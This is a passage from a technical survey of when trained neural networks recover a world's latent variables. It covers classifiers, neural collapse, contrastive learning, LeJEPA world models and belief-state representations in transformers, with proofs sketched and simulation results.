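Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, remove this requirement. They allow the latent variables almost any distribution and assume directly that each label's score is a weighted sum of them. What an optimal network recovers is then determined by n′, the number of independent directions in which the latent variables affect the labels. If the representation has at least n′ coordinates, the part the head uses is linear in z.

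With fewer than n′ coordinates, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, Zhou and Klindt compared linear and flexible encoders with 2 to 10 coordinates. The flexible encoders matched the true label probabilities better below 8 coordinates, and both kinds matched them almost perfectly at 8 or more.

These conditions limit how far the theorem applies to ImageNet classifiers. The vectors for a thousand labels have at most 999 independent differences, and the last representation of ResNet-50 has 2,048 coordinates, so the labels leave at least 1,049 directions undetermined. The vision transformer has only 768 coordinates, so it could have enough independent differences to cover them if its label vectors are varied enough.

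Two other assumptions are less restrictive. Classes need not be equally common, because unequal frequencies only add a constant to each label's score, as Zhou and Klindt point out. The scatter also need not be equal in all directions if it is Gaussian. If every class varies more in colour than in position, and by the same amounts, the squared terms cancel and the log-odds remain linear. If cubes vary more in colour than cones do, the log-odds become quadratic. Real categories surely differ in this way, since "dog" covers far more variety than "tennis ball".

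The theorem's result depends mostly on the assumption of linear scores. An optimal network will always find coordinates in which the true log-odds are linear. Whether those coordinates are position and hue, or something like the squared distance from the centre, depends on how people's labels relate to the world, and the theorem assumes a favourable relation.

Stronger assumptions can also remove the remaining linear mixture. Zhou and Klindt consider latent variables that are never negative and usually small, following an exponential distribution within each class. If the network has exactly one neuron per latent variable, and no neuron's activity can be negative, it cannot rotate the variables because that would push some activity below zero. A neuron could still represent the sum of two variables, so Zhou and Klindt fix the variance of each neuron and prefer the solution with the least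 total squared activity. For two standard exponential variables, a neuron that represents one of them has a mean square of 2, while one that represents their rescaled sum has the same variance but a mean square of 3, so the preferred solution gives each neuron one variable. In simulations, neurons lined up with single variables only when the latent variables followed this distribution and the network's output was restricted to non-negative values.

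### Neural collapse

Classifiers trained for a long time can end up with a very different representation. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) followed classifiers as training continued after they had stopped making errors on their training images. The variation within each class shrank relative to the variation between classes, and the representations of each class's images converged on their mean. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another. For three classes, that puts them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each label vector in the head came to point in the same direction as its class mean.

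A fully collapsed classifier would represent orange and pink objects of the same class identically, so no probe could recover their hue. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes such an encoder as assigning one code word to each class, and warns that it loses information needed to segment, complete or generate images.

The theorem and neural collapse concern different losses. The theorem is about the average loss over all possible data, where similar objects sometimes have different names. An orange object is called "green" 15% of the time, so a network that moved it to the centre of the reds would predict the wrong probabilities and have a higher loss. Neural collapse concerns the loss on a finite training set, where each picture has one name. A large network can memorise the names, including those of the few orange objects called green, and then keep lowering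 the loss by raising the score of each recorded name without limit. At that point, representing hue within a class no longer helps to lower the loss. If the image always determines the label, as it nearly does for cubes and balls, the loss would keep falling as the scores grew even with unlimited data.

The two results also differ in how many classes they need. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the class means can be arranged fully symmetrically only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of coordinates. The theorem requires at least one more class than coordinates. With three names and a two-coordinate representation, both conditions hold, and the outcome depends on whether the network learns the probabilities or memorises the names.

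Researchers dispute how far collapse goes in practice. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that the final representations of deep networks do not support the claim of complete collapse. In *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning with the information bottleneck*, Wang and Palmer (2023) cite work by Like Hui and colleagues, who found that collapse on the training images may not extend to new images, and that more collapse may impair transfer. A linear probe can still read position from a representation that looks almost collapsed. The usual measure of collapse compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, whereas a probe can magnify a small difference as much as necessary.

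Wang and Palmer regard collapse as useful because it brings the representation close to minimal in the information bottleneck sense. They trained pairs of networks on small photographs with a contrastive loss that treats images of the same class as matches. As collapse progressed, the representations in each pair became more similar up to a linear map. Representations from separate runs can therefore become more similar while losing detail about the images.

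Collapse would do less damage in DIET, where every photograph is its own class. Shrinking a class to a point would merge only the altered copies of one photograph, so differences between photographs can survive. The network would still lose whatever the alterations change, such as hue if some of the copies are recoloured.

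## Contrastive learning and prediction between embeddings

In contrastive learning, researchers choose which views of a scene count as a match, and that choice largely determines what the encoder recovers. If matched views differ slightly in every latent variable, the best possible encoder can recover all the variables. A variable whose values are unrelated across matched views doesn't help identify the match, so the encoder may discard it.

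### What the best score measures

A short calculation shows why the best InfoNCE score depends on the ratio p(y|x)/p(y), as van den Oord and colleagues found. Suppose the candidate set holds one view drawn as the match of x and several others drawn at random. If candidate i is the match, the probability of the whole set is

p(y_i | x) × Π_{j≠i} p(y_j) = [p(y_i | x) / p(y_i)] × Π_j p(y_j).

The last product is the same whichever candidate is the match. The correct probability for candidate i is therefore its ratio p(y_i | x)/p(y_i), divided by the sum of all the candidates' ratios. The InfoNCE loss has the same form, with exponentials of scores in place of the ratios, so it is lowest when the score of a candidate y is

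log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

plus a constant that may depend on x but not on y. The numerator is the probability of seeing the two views together as a matched pair, and the denominator is the probability of seeing them independently.

For example, suppose only the object's colour varies, there are eight equally common colours, and matched views have the same colour 90% of the time. Two views of the same colour then occur together 0.9/0.125 = 7.2 times as often as they would if the views were drawn independently, so their best score is log 7.2, about 2. For two different colours, the ratio is about 0.11 and the best score is about −2.2.

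For a continuous variable such as position, small changes between views are usually more common than large ones. The ratio then falls as the distance between the two latent states grows, so the scores contain information about that distance.

### From scores to distances

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that these scores can fix the representation almost completely. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

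- The latent vectors z lie on a sphere of radius 1, and all points on it are equally common.
- Given z, the latent vector z′ of the matching view has a probability proportional to exp(κ z · z′). This is the same bell-shaped cluster as in the classification theorem, but its centre is the other view instead of a class direction.
- The data-generating process g is invertible.
- One encoder processes both views. Its outputs lie on a sphere of suitable radius, it is flexible enough to match the true probabilities, and training uses an unlimited number of false candidates.

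Hue fits the first two assumptions if all hues are equally common and matched views differ by a small random shift around the colour wheel.

Since every z′ is equally common, the log ratio is κ z · z′ plus a constant. The network's score is f(x) · f(y)/τ, where τ is a fixed number called the temperature. An optimal encoder therefore satisfies

f(x) · f(y) = r² z · z′, with r² = τκ,

for every pair of views. Its outputs lie on a sphere of radius r, which gives

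|f(x) − f(y)|² = 2r² − 2 f(x) · f(y) = r² |z − z′|².

The distance between two representations is thus r times the distance between the two latent states. On the colour wheel, opposite hues are twice as far apart as hues separated by 60 degrees, so their representations are too. A map that multiplies every distance on a sphere by the same factor can only rotate, reflect and rescale it. So the encoder recovers the latent variables up to rotation, reflection and scale.

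This guarantee is stronger than the classification theorem's, because a classifier's label vectors can compensate for any invertible linear map A. In contrastive learning with a shared encoder, the same map acts on both views. If f(x) = Az and f(y) = Az′, then f(x) · f(y) equals zᵀAᵀAz′, which matches r² z · z′ only if A is r times a rotation or reflection.

Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a version for latent variables that fill a box. In this version, the loss must compare representations using the same kind of distance that governs how matched views differ. If this is not the ordinary straight-line distance, the encoder can recover each variable separately, up to order, sign and scale. For example, if distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart. After a 45-degree rotation, they are about 1.41 apart, so a rotated representation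 would give the wrong scores.

Zimmermann and colleagues simulated observations by passing ten latent variables through a random invertible network. A linear map from the raw observations explained about 67% of the variance in the latent variables. A linear map from the contrastive encoder's output explained 99.4%, close to the 99.7% for a network trained on the true latent values. The encoder's figure stayed above 98% when they violated the assumptions about the distribution of latent states, the noise between views and the shape of the space.

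Separating the variables was less robust. The average correlation between learned and true variables was at least 98.6% when the encoder had either the right box or the right kind of noise. With neither, it fell to between 44% and 60%, compared with 47% for the raw observations.

Linear recovery also failed when the latent states clustered more tightly than matched views do. Two random views are then about as similar as a matched pair, so the network cannot distinguish matched pairs from random ones.

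### How the choice of pairs removes colour

Suppose that matched views show an object in nearly the same position, but software paints it a random colour in each view. The colour in one view provides no information about the colour in the other, so colour cancels out of the ratio. Writing a for position and c for colour,

p(a′, c′ | a, c) / p(a′, c′) = p(a′ | a) p(c′) / (p(a′) p(c′)) = p(a′ | a) / p(a′).

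Two images that differ only in colour now have the same optimal scores against every candidate. They must also have the same representation if the candidate vectors vary in enough directions, by the argument of Roeder and colleagues. Contrastive learning can therefore remove colour from an optimal encoder's representation, whereas a classifier with three shape labels leaves many directions unused, and these can still encode colour.

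Researchers use "content" for what matched views share and "style" for what changes between them. *DSReg* cites 2021 work by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues among results that use counterfactual views, which show how a scene would have looked if some of its variables had been different.

In the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues, every latent variable changes between views, but the encoder loses none of them. Here it discards colour because one view reveals less about the hue in the other. Hue helps to find the match if the software shifts it by only a few degrees, since orange objects still match orange or reddish ones, but not if the software draws a new hue at random. Researchers call such alterations augmentations, and real ones can lie anywhere between these extremes.

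Two crops from one photograph share its lighting and tint, so a network could match them by tint without representing the object. Random recolouring prevents this by teaching the encoder to ignore colour, but that makes the encoder a poor starting point for judging whether fruit is ripe or a traffic light is red. Researchers' choice of pairs therefore determines which family of tasks the encoder suits, whether or not they state it.

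### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

The random alternatives in contrastive learning prevent the network from giving every view the same representation. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which can work without such alternatives. A JEPA encodes two related observations, such as two frames of a video, and learns to predict the embedding, or representation, of one from the embedding of the other.

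LeCun's main argument is that a network that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree, the leaves may cover far more pixels than the ball, and their movements are hard to predict, so they could account for most of a pixel predictor's loss. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its embedding and avoid this error. On the ladder of state abstractions, predicting pixels requires the encoder to keep whatever helps to predict the next observation, while predicting embeddings requires only a self-predictive representation.

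However, the features that are easiest to predict may not be the ones that matter. A background that stays the same throughout each video is easier to predict than the ball. Vlad Sobal and colleagues, including LeCun, had already reported in 2022 that JEPAs focus on slowly changing features.

A JEPA also needs protection against collapsing to a constant embedding. Earlier methods used devices such as a slowly updated copy of the encoder. In 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA, which instead pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Its regulariser, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and penalises the difference between the distribution along each direction and a standard Gaussian, so a constant embedding gets a large penalty.

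### Why a linear encoder wins in a Gaussian world

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that this method recovers the latent variables of a particular kind of world. The world has N independent latent variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Two matched views have latent vectors z and

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's values in the two views. The encoder has N coordinates. It minimises the average squared distance between f(x) and f(x′), subject to the constraint that f(x) has a standard Gaussian distribution.

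Because every coordinate has variance 1, it contributes 2 − 2C to the loss, where C is its correlation across the two views. The encoder therefore needs the coordinates with the highest correlation. Let ρ = 0.9. A coordinate that equals one latent variable has a correlation of 0.9. For one that depends on the variable's square, the noise gives

E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so its correlation is ρ², or 0.81. A product of two different latent variables, such as position times colour, also has a correlation of 0.81, because each factor loses a tenth. For the corresponding cubic feature, it is 0.729.

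Any coordinate with finite variance is a sum of such terms, called Hermite polynomials, and terms of different degree do not correlate across the views. If a share w_d of the coordinate's variance comes from terms of degree d, its correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

This is an average of ρ and smaller numbers, so it reaches ρ only if the coordinate is entirely linear. For example, if ρ = 0.9 and 10% of the variance is quadratic, the correlation is 0.891. At the optimum, every coordinate is therefore a linear function of z. Since the coordinates are also uncorrelated, f(x) = Qz for some rotation or reflection Q.

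The result rules out the spiral described in the discussion of low training loss. The spiral does not change the regulariser's value, but it makes matched views less alike. A rotation by one fixed angle remains possible because it affects neither part of the loss. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, although they took several standard results as axioms.

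### Whether the latent variables have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds with additive noise and independent latent variables that have the same distribution in both views. They require the encoder's coordinates to be uncorrelated and have variance 1, a constraint called whitening. If every optimal encoder under this constraint is linear in such a world, the latent variables must be Gaussian.

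The proof looks for the feature of a latent variable that changes most slowly. When time is continuous, a feature φ that fades at rate λ satisfies

K [φ″ + (log p)′ φ′] = −λφ,

where p is the variable's distribution and K measures the strength of the noise. If the feature is the variable itself, then φ = z, φ′ = 1 and φ″ = 0, which leaves K (log p)′ = −λz. Integrating gives log p = −λz²/(2K) plus a constant, which is a Gaussian. When the variable has another distribution, the slowest feature, where one exists, is a curved function of it that still always rises or always falls.

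A Gaussian distribution is necessary here but not sufficient. The spectral argument does not apply to transitions that preserve the Gaussian distribution but flip the sign of values near zero between views. Klindt and colleagues credit Siddharth Ancha with pointing out these transitions.

The converse also depends on the whitening constraint. In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues give a second proof, for smooth invertible maps and very small changes between views. This proof works for any distribution of the latent variables if the constraint forces the embeddings to have the same distribution, but nobody knows that distribution in advance. Zimmermann and colleagues can recover variables distributed uniformly over a box because they assume the distribution and build the matching distance into the loss.

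Klindt and colleagues give two reasons for treating real latent variables as Gaussian. A Gaussian requires the fewest assumptions for a given mean and variance, and variables relevant to a task often sum many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian. They acknowledge that these are arguments rather than evidence. An object's shape is a clear counterexample, because it may be a cube or a ball but nothing in between.

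The objection is less serious than it seems for continuous variables, because their distribution depends on the units. A position that is uniform between 0 and 1 becomes Gaussian under the transformation Φ⁻¹ from the earlier rotation example. If the transformed position changes between views as the theorem requires, the encoder recovers it, and a linear probe for the original position still explains about 95% of the variance. A gently curved scale therefore reduces the probe's accuracy only slightly. It would be much more serious if the encoder mixed position and colour in a way that no linear map could undo.

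### Thousands of simulated variables

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem with up to 4,096 Gaussian latent variables, which an invertible network mixed into observations. They compared SIGReg with InfoNCE and with VICReg, which only controls the variances and correlations of the coordinates. The table gives the share of variance in the latent variables that a linear map from each trained encoder explained. A linear map directly from the observations explained 72% to 78%.

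| Latent variables | SIGReg | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 56.7% |
| 2,048 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 72.7% |
| 4,096 | 66.3% | 65.2% | 72.7% |

The failures seem to come from the training set-up. InfoNCE's similarity score used a fixed scale. With many variables, even matched views were so far apart on that scale that their similarity rounded to zero, which left nothing to learn from. At 4,096 variables, each training step used only 256 examples, too few to estimate all the correlations. With 1,024 examples per step, SIGReg recovered 99.9% again.

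The conditions were favourable because the data satisfied every assumption, new examples were unlimited, and the encoder had the same layer structure as the inverse of the network that scrambled the variables. The experiment shows that the loss has the right optimum and that training can find it at scale, but an ordinary image encoder does not have these advantages.

### A robot arm and the policy that moves it

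A simulated arm with two joints provides a harder test. Its latent state is the shoulder and wrist angles, and the encoder sees only 64-by-64-pixel images. When Klindt and colleagues drew the poses from a Gaussian distribution, a linear map from the embedding explained 95% of the variance in the angles if the matched views were made with ρ = 0.99, and 67% if they were made with ρ = 0.3.

They then took pairs of frames from recordings of a trained policy, which moves the arm towards targets. In these recordings the joint angles were far from Gaussian, and the wrist spent much of its time near two extreme positions. The results depended on how far apart the two frames were.

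| Frames apart | Shoulder, from embedding | Wrist, from embedding | Embedding, from both angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Each entry is the share of variance explained, and a negative value means that the map did worse than always guessing the average. Klindt and colleagues emphasise that the total never exceeds 0.5, compared with 0.95 for random poses. But 0.5 is the best result for predicting the embedding from the angles. A probe predicts the angles from the embedding, and the best balanced result for that is about 0.8 for each joint. The policy's data clearly made the encoder worse, though by less than the comparison of 0.5 with 0.95 suggests.

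The experiment cannot isolate the cause because the recordings violate several assumptions at once. The joints also move at different speeds, and the shoulder can turn past a half-circle, where its recorded angle and its appearance no longer correspond one to one. In addition, Klindt and colleagues scored all the encoders on the same pictures of Gaussian poses, so those trained on the policy's recordings were tested on an unfamiliar mix of poses.

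The first row shows a limit of one-step prediction. The arm hardly moves between consecutive frames, and the correlations for the two joints are 1.000 and 0.999. Almost any smooth function of the picture stays nearly the same, so the loss barely distinguishes a good encoder from a bad one. Van den Oord and colleagues found a similar limit in speech, where a network trained to predict 20 milliseconds ahead learned almost nothing about phones.

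A further theorem makes the problem precise. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance, let ε measure how far the coordinates are from being white, and let D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). The average squared distance between f(x) and the nearest rotation of z is then at most

D + (ε + D)².

The denominator of D is 0.18 at ρ = 0.9 and about 0.002 at ρ = 0.999, so the same excess loss allows about 90 times as much nonlinearity when the views are nearly identical. But the arm encoders trained on Gaussian poses did as well at ρ = 0.99 as at any lower value, so high correlation isn't always harmful. The whole loss shrinks as ρ approaches 1, and the excess can shrink with it.

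### Slow variables crowd out fast ones

The theorem assumes that every latent variable has the same correlation ρ across views. Suppose instead that position has a correlation of 0.95 and colour 0.85. The square of position has a correlation of 0.95², or about 0.90, which is higher than colour's. If an encoder's two coordinates only have to be uncorrelated, it does better to represent position twice, once directly and once squared, than to represent both position and colour. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in their simulations. The encoder avoids it only if the fastest variable loses its correlation less than twice as fast as the slowest.

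Separating content from style is the extreme case of the same effect. If software redraws a colour at random, its correlation is zero, so any function of position is preferable to it.

An encoder may also have fewer or more coordinates than the world has latent variables. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder four coordinates for eight equally slow variables, it kept a four-dimensional part of the latent state nearly intact and lost the rest, so a linear map explained 49% of the variance. With too many coordinates, the result depended on how the world scrambled its variables. In one simulation the extra coordinates shrank to almost zero, and in another they filled with nonlinear functions of variables that the encoder already represented. Real scenes surely have more latent variables than any encoder has coordinates, and it is still unknown which ones an encoder keeps when several are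 equally slow.

### What a rotation preserves for planning

Recovery up to rotation matters for planning because rotations preserve distances. Suppose a robot must move its arm into the pose shown in a goal picture. If z is the current latent state, z* the goal and Q the rotation, the distance between their embeddings is |Qz − Qz*| = |z − z*|. A planner that minimises this distance therefore chooses the same actions as one that uses the true angles, without needing Q. An arbitrary linear map can distort distances. If it stretched the shoulder angle tenfold, for example, the planner would give very little weight to the wrist.

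Klindt and colleagues prove this for any cost function that rotation leaves unchanged, provided the planner knows how actions change the embedding. The rotation condition excludes cost functions that single out one variable, such as a penalty for bending the wrist. An engineer could still define such a penalty on the embedding, but would first have to find which direction in it corresponds to the wrist.

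The geometry was tested on 30 pairs of start and goal pictures by drawing a straight line between each pair's embeddings and looking up the nearest stored picture at regular points along it. The encoder trained on Gaussian poses gave paths statistically indistinguishable in length from those made by moving the true angles in a straight line. The encoder trained on the policy's recordings gave longer, curved paths. The test supports the claim about distances more than the claim about control, because no planner chose motor commands.

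### Natural photographs

Klindt and colleagues used the ImageNet-X annotations to test encoders on everyday photographs, as Reizinger and colleagues had done with classifiers. They trained linear classifiers on embeddings from several encoders and averaged the accuracy over the nine factors with more than 1,000 balanced examples, where guessing would give 50%.

| Encoder | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
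| LeJEPA | 67.7% |
| iBOT | 62.8% |
| DINO | 58.9% |
| DINOv2, with far more training data | 65.6% |
| DINOv3, with far more training data | 64.5% |
| untrained network | 54.5% |
| raw pixels | 53.3% |

LeJEPA, DINO and iBOT used the same photographs, architecture and training schedule, so the comparison among them mainly reflects the training objective. LeJEPA did best on eight of the nine factors. However, every encoder's output had to fit into 64 coordinates. LeJEPA's loss had shaped a 64-coordinate output, whereas the other encoders' outputs had to be compressed from 768 coordinates and probably lost some information.

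Even LeJEPA's accuracy was modest, at 60.5% for pose and 59.4% for background. Noisy human annotations limit what any encoder could score, and using small networks as probes added only one to three percentage points. The result is consistent with partial linear recovery of some factors, but we would also expect it from an encoder that has learned generally useful features.

### Adding actions

The LeJEPA theorem concerns the state sense of a world model. It is about recovering how the state drifts between views, not what happens when an agent acts. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to actions. The system encodes the current frame, then predicts the next frame's embedding from the current embedding and the action. The loss is the squared prediction error plus a SIGReg term. Training uses recorded frames and actions, without rewards or a pretrained encoder.

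To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal and uses its own predictions to test many action sequences. It repeatedly refines the sequences predicted to end closest to the goal's embedding, carries out the first few actions of the best one, and plans again. On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into place, its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's, an earlier JEPA that also learned from pixels. It also did better on Push-T than DINO-WM, which uses a frozen image encoder, and planned up to 48 times faster. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions.

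Linear probes recovered much of the physical state from the embedding. On Push-T, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.974 for the agent's location, 0.986 for the block's location and 0.902 for the block's angle. A small nonlinear network raised the correlation for the angle to 0.990, so the embedding contained the angle, but not entirely in linear form. Angles also jump from 360 degrees back to 0, which makes them harder for any linear probe to predict.

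Maes and colleagues then edited recordings and measured how far the next frame's embedding was from the prediction. When an object jumped to a random place, the error rose significantly in all three environments. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This is consistent with LeCun's argument, since colour has no effect on how a block moves. It doesn't show that the encoder dropped colour, because the colour change may have moved the embedding less than the jump did.

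The system did worst in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that a world with so few variables cannot easily fill a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud. Klindt and colleagues had seen surplus coordinates encode nonlinear functions of the same variables, which would fit this explanation.

No one has yet proved that such a system recovers the true effects of actions. A flexible predictor could, in principle, compensate for a distorted embedding without raising the loss. When Klindt and colleagues added predictors to a simulation with eight latent variables and no actions, recovery stayed at about 99% with both linear and nonlinear predictors, but they have no proof for the nonlinear case. They expect that a guarantee for actions would require the actions to move the world in every latent direction. For example, an agent that never lifts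 anything gives the encoder little evidence about weight. They also mention another route, preventing collapse by having the network infer the action from the states before and after it, which might remove the need for Gaussian variables.

### Separating variables that remain mixed

An embedding that recovers the world's variables up to rotation can still mix position and colour in every coordinate. In a Gaussian world, no statistical test on the embeddings alone can separate them. *DSReg* instead uses information about which parts of the observation each variable affects.

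Suppose one latent variable affects observed quantities 1 and 2, and another affects only quantity 3, for a total of three links. If the representation rotates the pair by 45 degrees, each new coordinate affects all three quantities, which makes six links. The method starts from a trained encoder and searches for the rotation with the fewest links. It needs no decoder and does not retrain the encoder.

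*DSReg* proves that this search recovers every variable, up to order and sign, under three conditions. The encoder must already have recovered the latent state up to rotation. No two variables may affect exactly the same set of observed quantities, though the sets may overlap or one may contain the other. The effects of different variables on an observed quantity must not cancel in a fixed combination. These conditions are weaker than those in several earlier theorems.

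Even so, they can fail in a very simple scene. In a grey-scale picture of one object on a plain background, the object's position and shade both affect every pixel the object can reach, because a link counts if it is active in any appreciable share of states. If the observed quantities are pixels, the theorem therefore cannot separate position from shade. It could separate the object's position from the brightness of a lamp fixed in one corner, provided the lamp lights only its own part of the picture.

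## Next-token prediction: what a good guesser has to keep track of

Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.2. A predictor sees only the results and has to give the probability of heads on the next toss.

Suppose the first three tosses are heads, heads, tails. Coin A gives this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and coin B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability that the coin is A has therefore risen from 0.5 to 0.128/0.160 = 0.8, and the probability of heads on the next toss is

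0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The best predictor has to track how likely it is that the coin is coin A, although no toss shows which coin it is. Each head multiplies the odds on coin A by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the predictor needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails. After a single head, it gives the next toss a 0.68 probability of heads, the same as after heads, heads, tails.

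Most of the recovery theorems in earlier sections assumed that the input determines the latent variables. A few sentences rarely determine the whole situation they describe, just as three tosses do not determine which coin was tossed. A predictor of text can therefore recover at most the probability of each latent state given the text so far. In the coin example, that probability soon approaches certainty for one coin. After 16 heads and 4 tails, the odds on coin A are about 17 million to one.

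### Beliefs about a state that changes

Suppose that after each toss, someone swaps the coin for the other one with probability 0.1. The count is no longer enough, because recent tosses are better evidence about the current coin. The probability that the next toss uses coin A is 0.55 after heads, heads, tails, but 0.77 after tails, heads, heads.

This system is a hidden Markov model. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on the current hidden state. Let the row vector η list the predictor's probability for each hidden state. Let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting token x and moving from state i to state j. After seeing x, the new belief is

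η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the predictor should have given to x, so the same calculation produces the forecast.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief state more generally, as any summary of the past that predicts the entire future as well as the whole past does. Predicting a sequence can require a much richer state than generating it. The coin system has only two hidden states, but its predictor has a different belief state for almost every history.

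### A fractal inside a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether transformers represent such beliefs by training small ones to predict tokens from hidden Markov models with three to five states. They then looked for the correct beliefs in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to.

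One of their systems, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that arise from all possible token sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 coordinates of the network's final layer to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared in the 80% of the data left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best linear map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

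The match does not show that the network represents more than next-token probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Mess3 the belief is a linear function of those probabilities, so a network that represented only them would produce the same fractal. The coin example has the same limitation, since the probability of heads is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in coin A.

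Shai and colleagues also did not establish how the network computes the beliefs. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), attributes the geometry to an attention-based algorithm that performs a constrained version of the belief update.

### The same next token and a different future

One text begins "The cube stood at the left edge. She" and another begins "The cube stood at the right edge. She". The next word probably has much the same probabilities in both. But if both continue "slid it all the way across. It now stands at the", the next word should be "right" in the first text and "left" in the second.

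Shai and colleagues give an exact example, a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If a predictor starts at an unknown point and sees "01", the next token must be the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", the 1 could have been either the fixed one or the random one, and 0 and 1 are again equally likely. But if the next token is 0, the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case ("010") and 1 in the second ("100").

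At the position where the contexts are "01" and "10", the loss depends only on the next-token probabilities, which are the same for both. A network can therefore give both contexts the same representation without raising the loss at that position, and in the last layer it may even have to. By the argument of Roeder and colleagues, an optimal network's last layer gives two contexts the same vector if all their log-odds are equal and the token vectors vary in enough directions. The condition on the token vectors, which makes the last layer identifiable, therefore also makes it merge contexts that differ only in what comes after the next token.

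The loss at the next position does depend on the difference, so the network has to recover it. A recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size state from one step to the next, must keep the distinction in that state. A transformer doesn't have to, because attention gives later positions access to earlier ones. At the third token, it can work out what comes next from "010" or "100" without having stored a belief at the second. Teoh and colleagues conclude that a transformer has no inherent incentive to compress the past into a summary at every position. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a network can predict the next token perfectly even if the input to its output head is not a belief state. The same holds for networks that predict a fixed number of tokens ahead.

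In an idealised model, even contexts with different next-token probabilities can become hard to tell apart. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) treats each context's vector as a free parameter instead of the output of a network. As the loss approaches its minimum, the vectors of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens grow without limit in the same direction. Smaller differences between these vectors still encode how likely each token is. This resembles neural collapse in classifiers, with sets of possible tokens in place of classes.

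### What trained networks do in the hard case

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The optimal predictor has 36 beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Linear reconstruction of these beliefs worked well from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variance in distances between the reconstructed ones, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%.

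The network therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token, although not in its final layer. The reconstruction improved as the network's loss fell, so training contributed to it. Combining the layers also gives a linear map more coordinates, which could make any reconstruction look better.

Low loss did not require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves the same task perfectly even though its beliefs are not a linear function of its activations. Training evidently led to a linear solution in this case for some reason other than the loss.

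Researchers can also change the training task to require belief states. Teoh and colleagues add a small network that has to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. If the transformer gave "01" and "10" the same vector, then after another 0 the small network would predict the same new vector for both. The head would then make the same forecast for both, although the right answers are 0 and 1. A transformer that meets both objectives perfectly must therefore give the two contexts different vectors. The same argument applies to every future token, so the vector has to be a belief state.

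In their experiments, the extra loss gave more compact representations and better planning than next-token prediction alone. The theorem does not guarantee that the representation is compact or has a simple form, because a complete record of all past tokens also counts as a belief state under their definition.

### Several hidden variables at once

A text may leave two independent facts uncertain, such as an object's shape and its position. Suppose the object is a cube with probability 0.7 and on the left with probability 0.6. A network can represent these two numbers, or it can represent the probabilities of the four combinations, which are 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. For N variables with three values each, the combined form needs 3^N − 1 coordinates, while the separate form needs only 2N.

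In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes running in parallel. Each token stood for one combination of the five outputs, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. A combined belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in a total of 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the network's activations fell to about 10. Networks with 480 coordinates, which had room for the combined belief, gave similar results.

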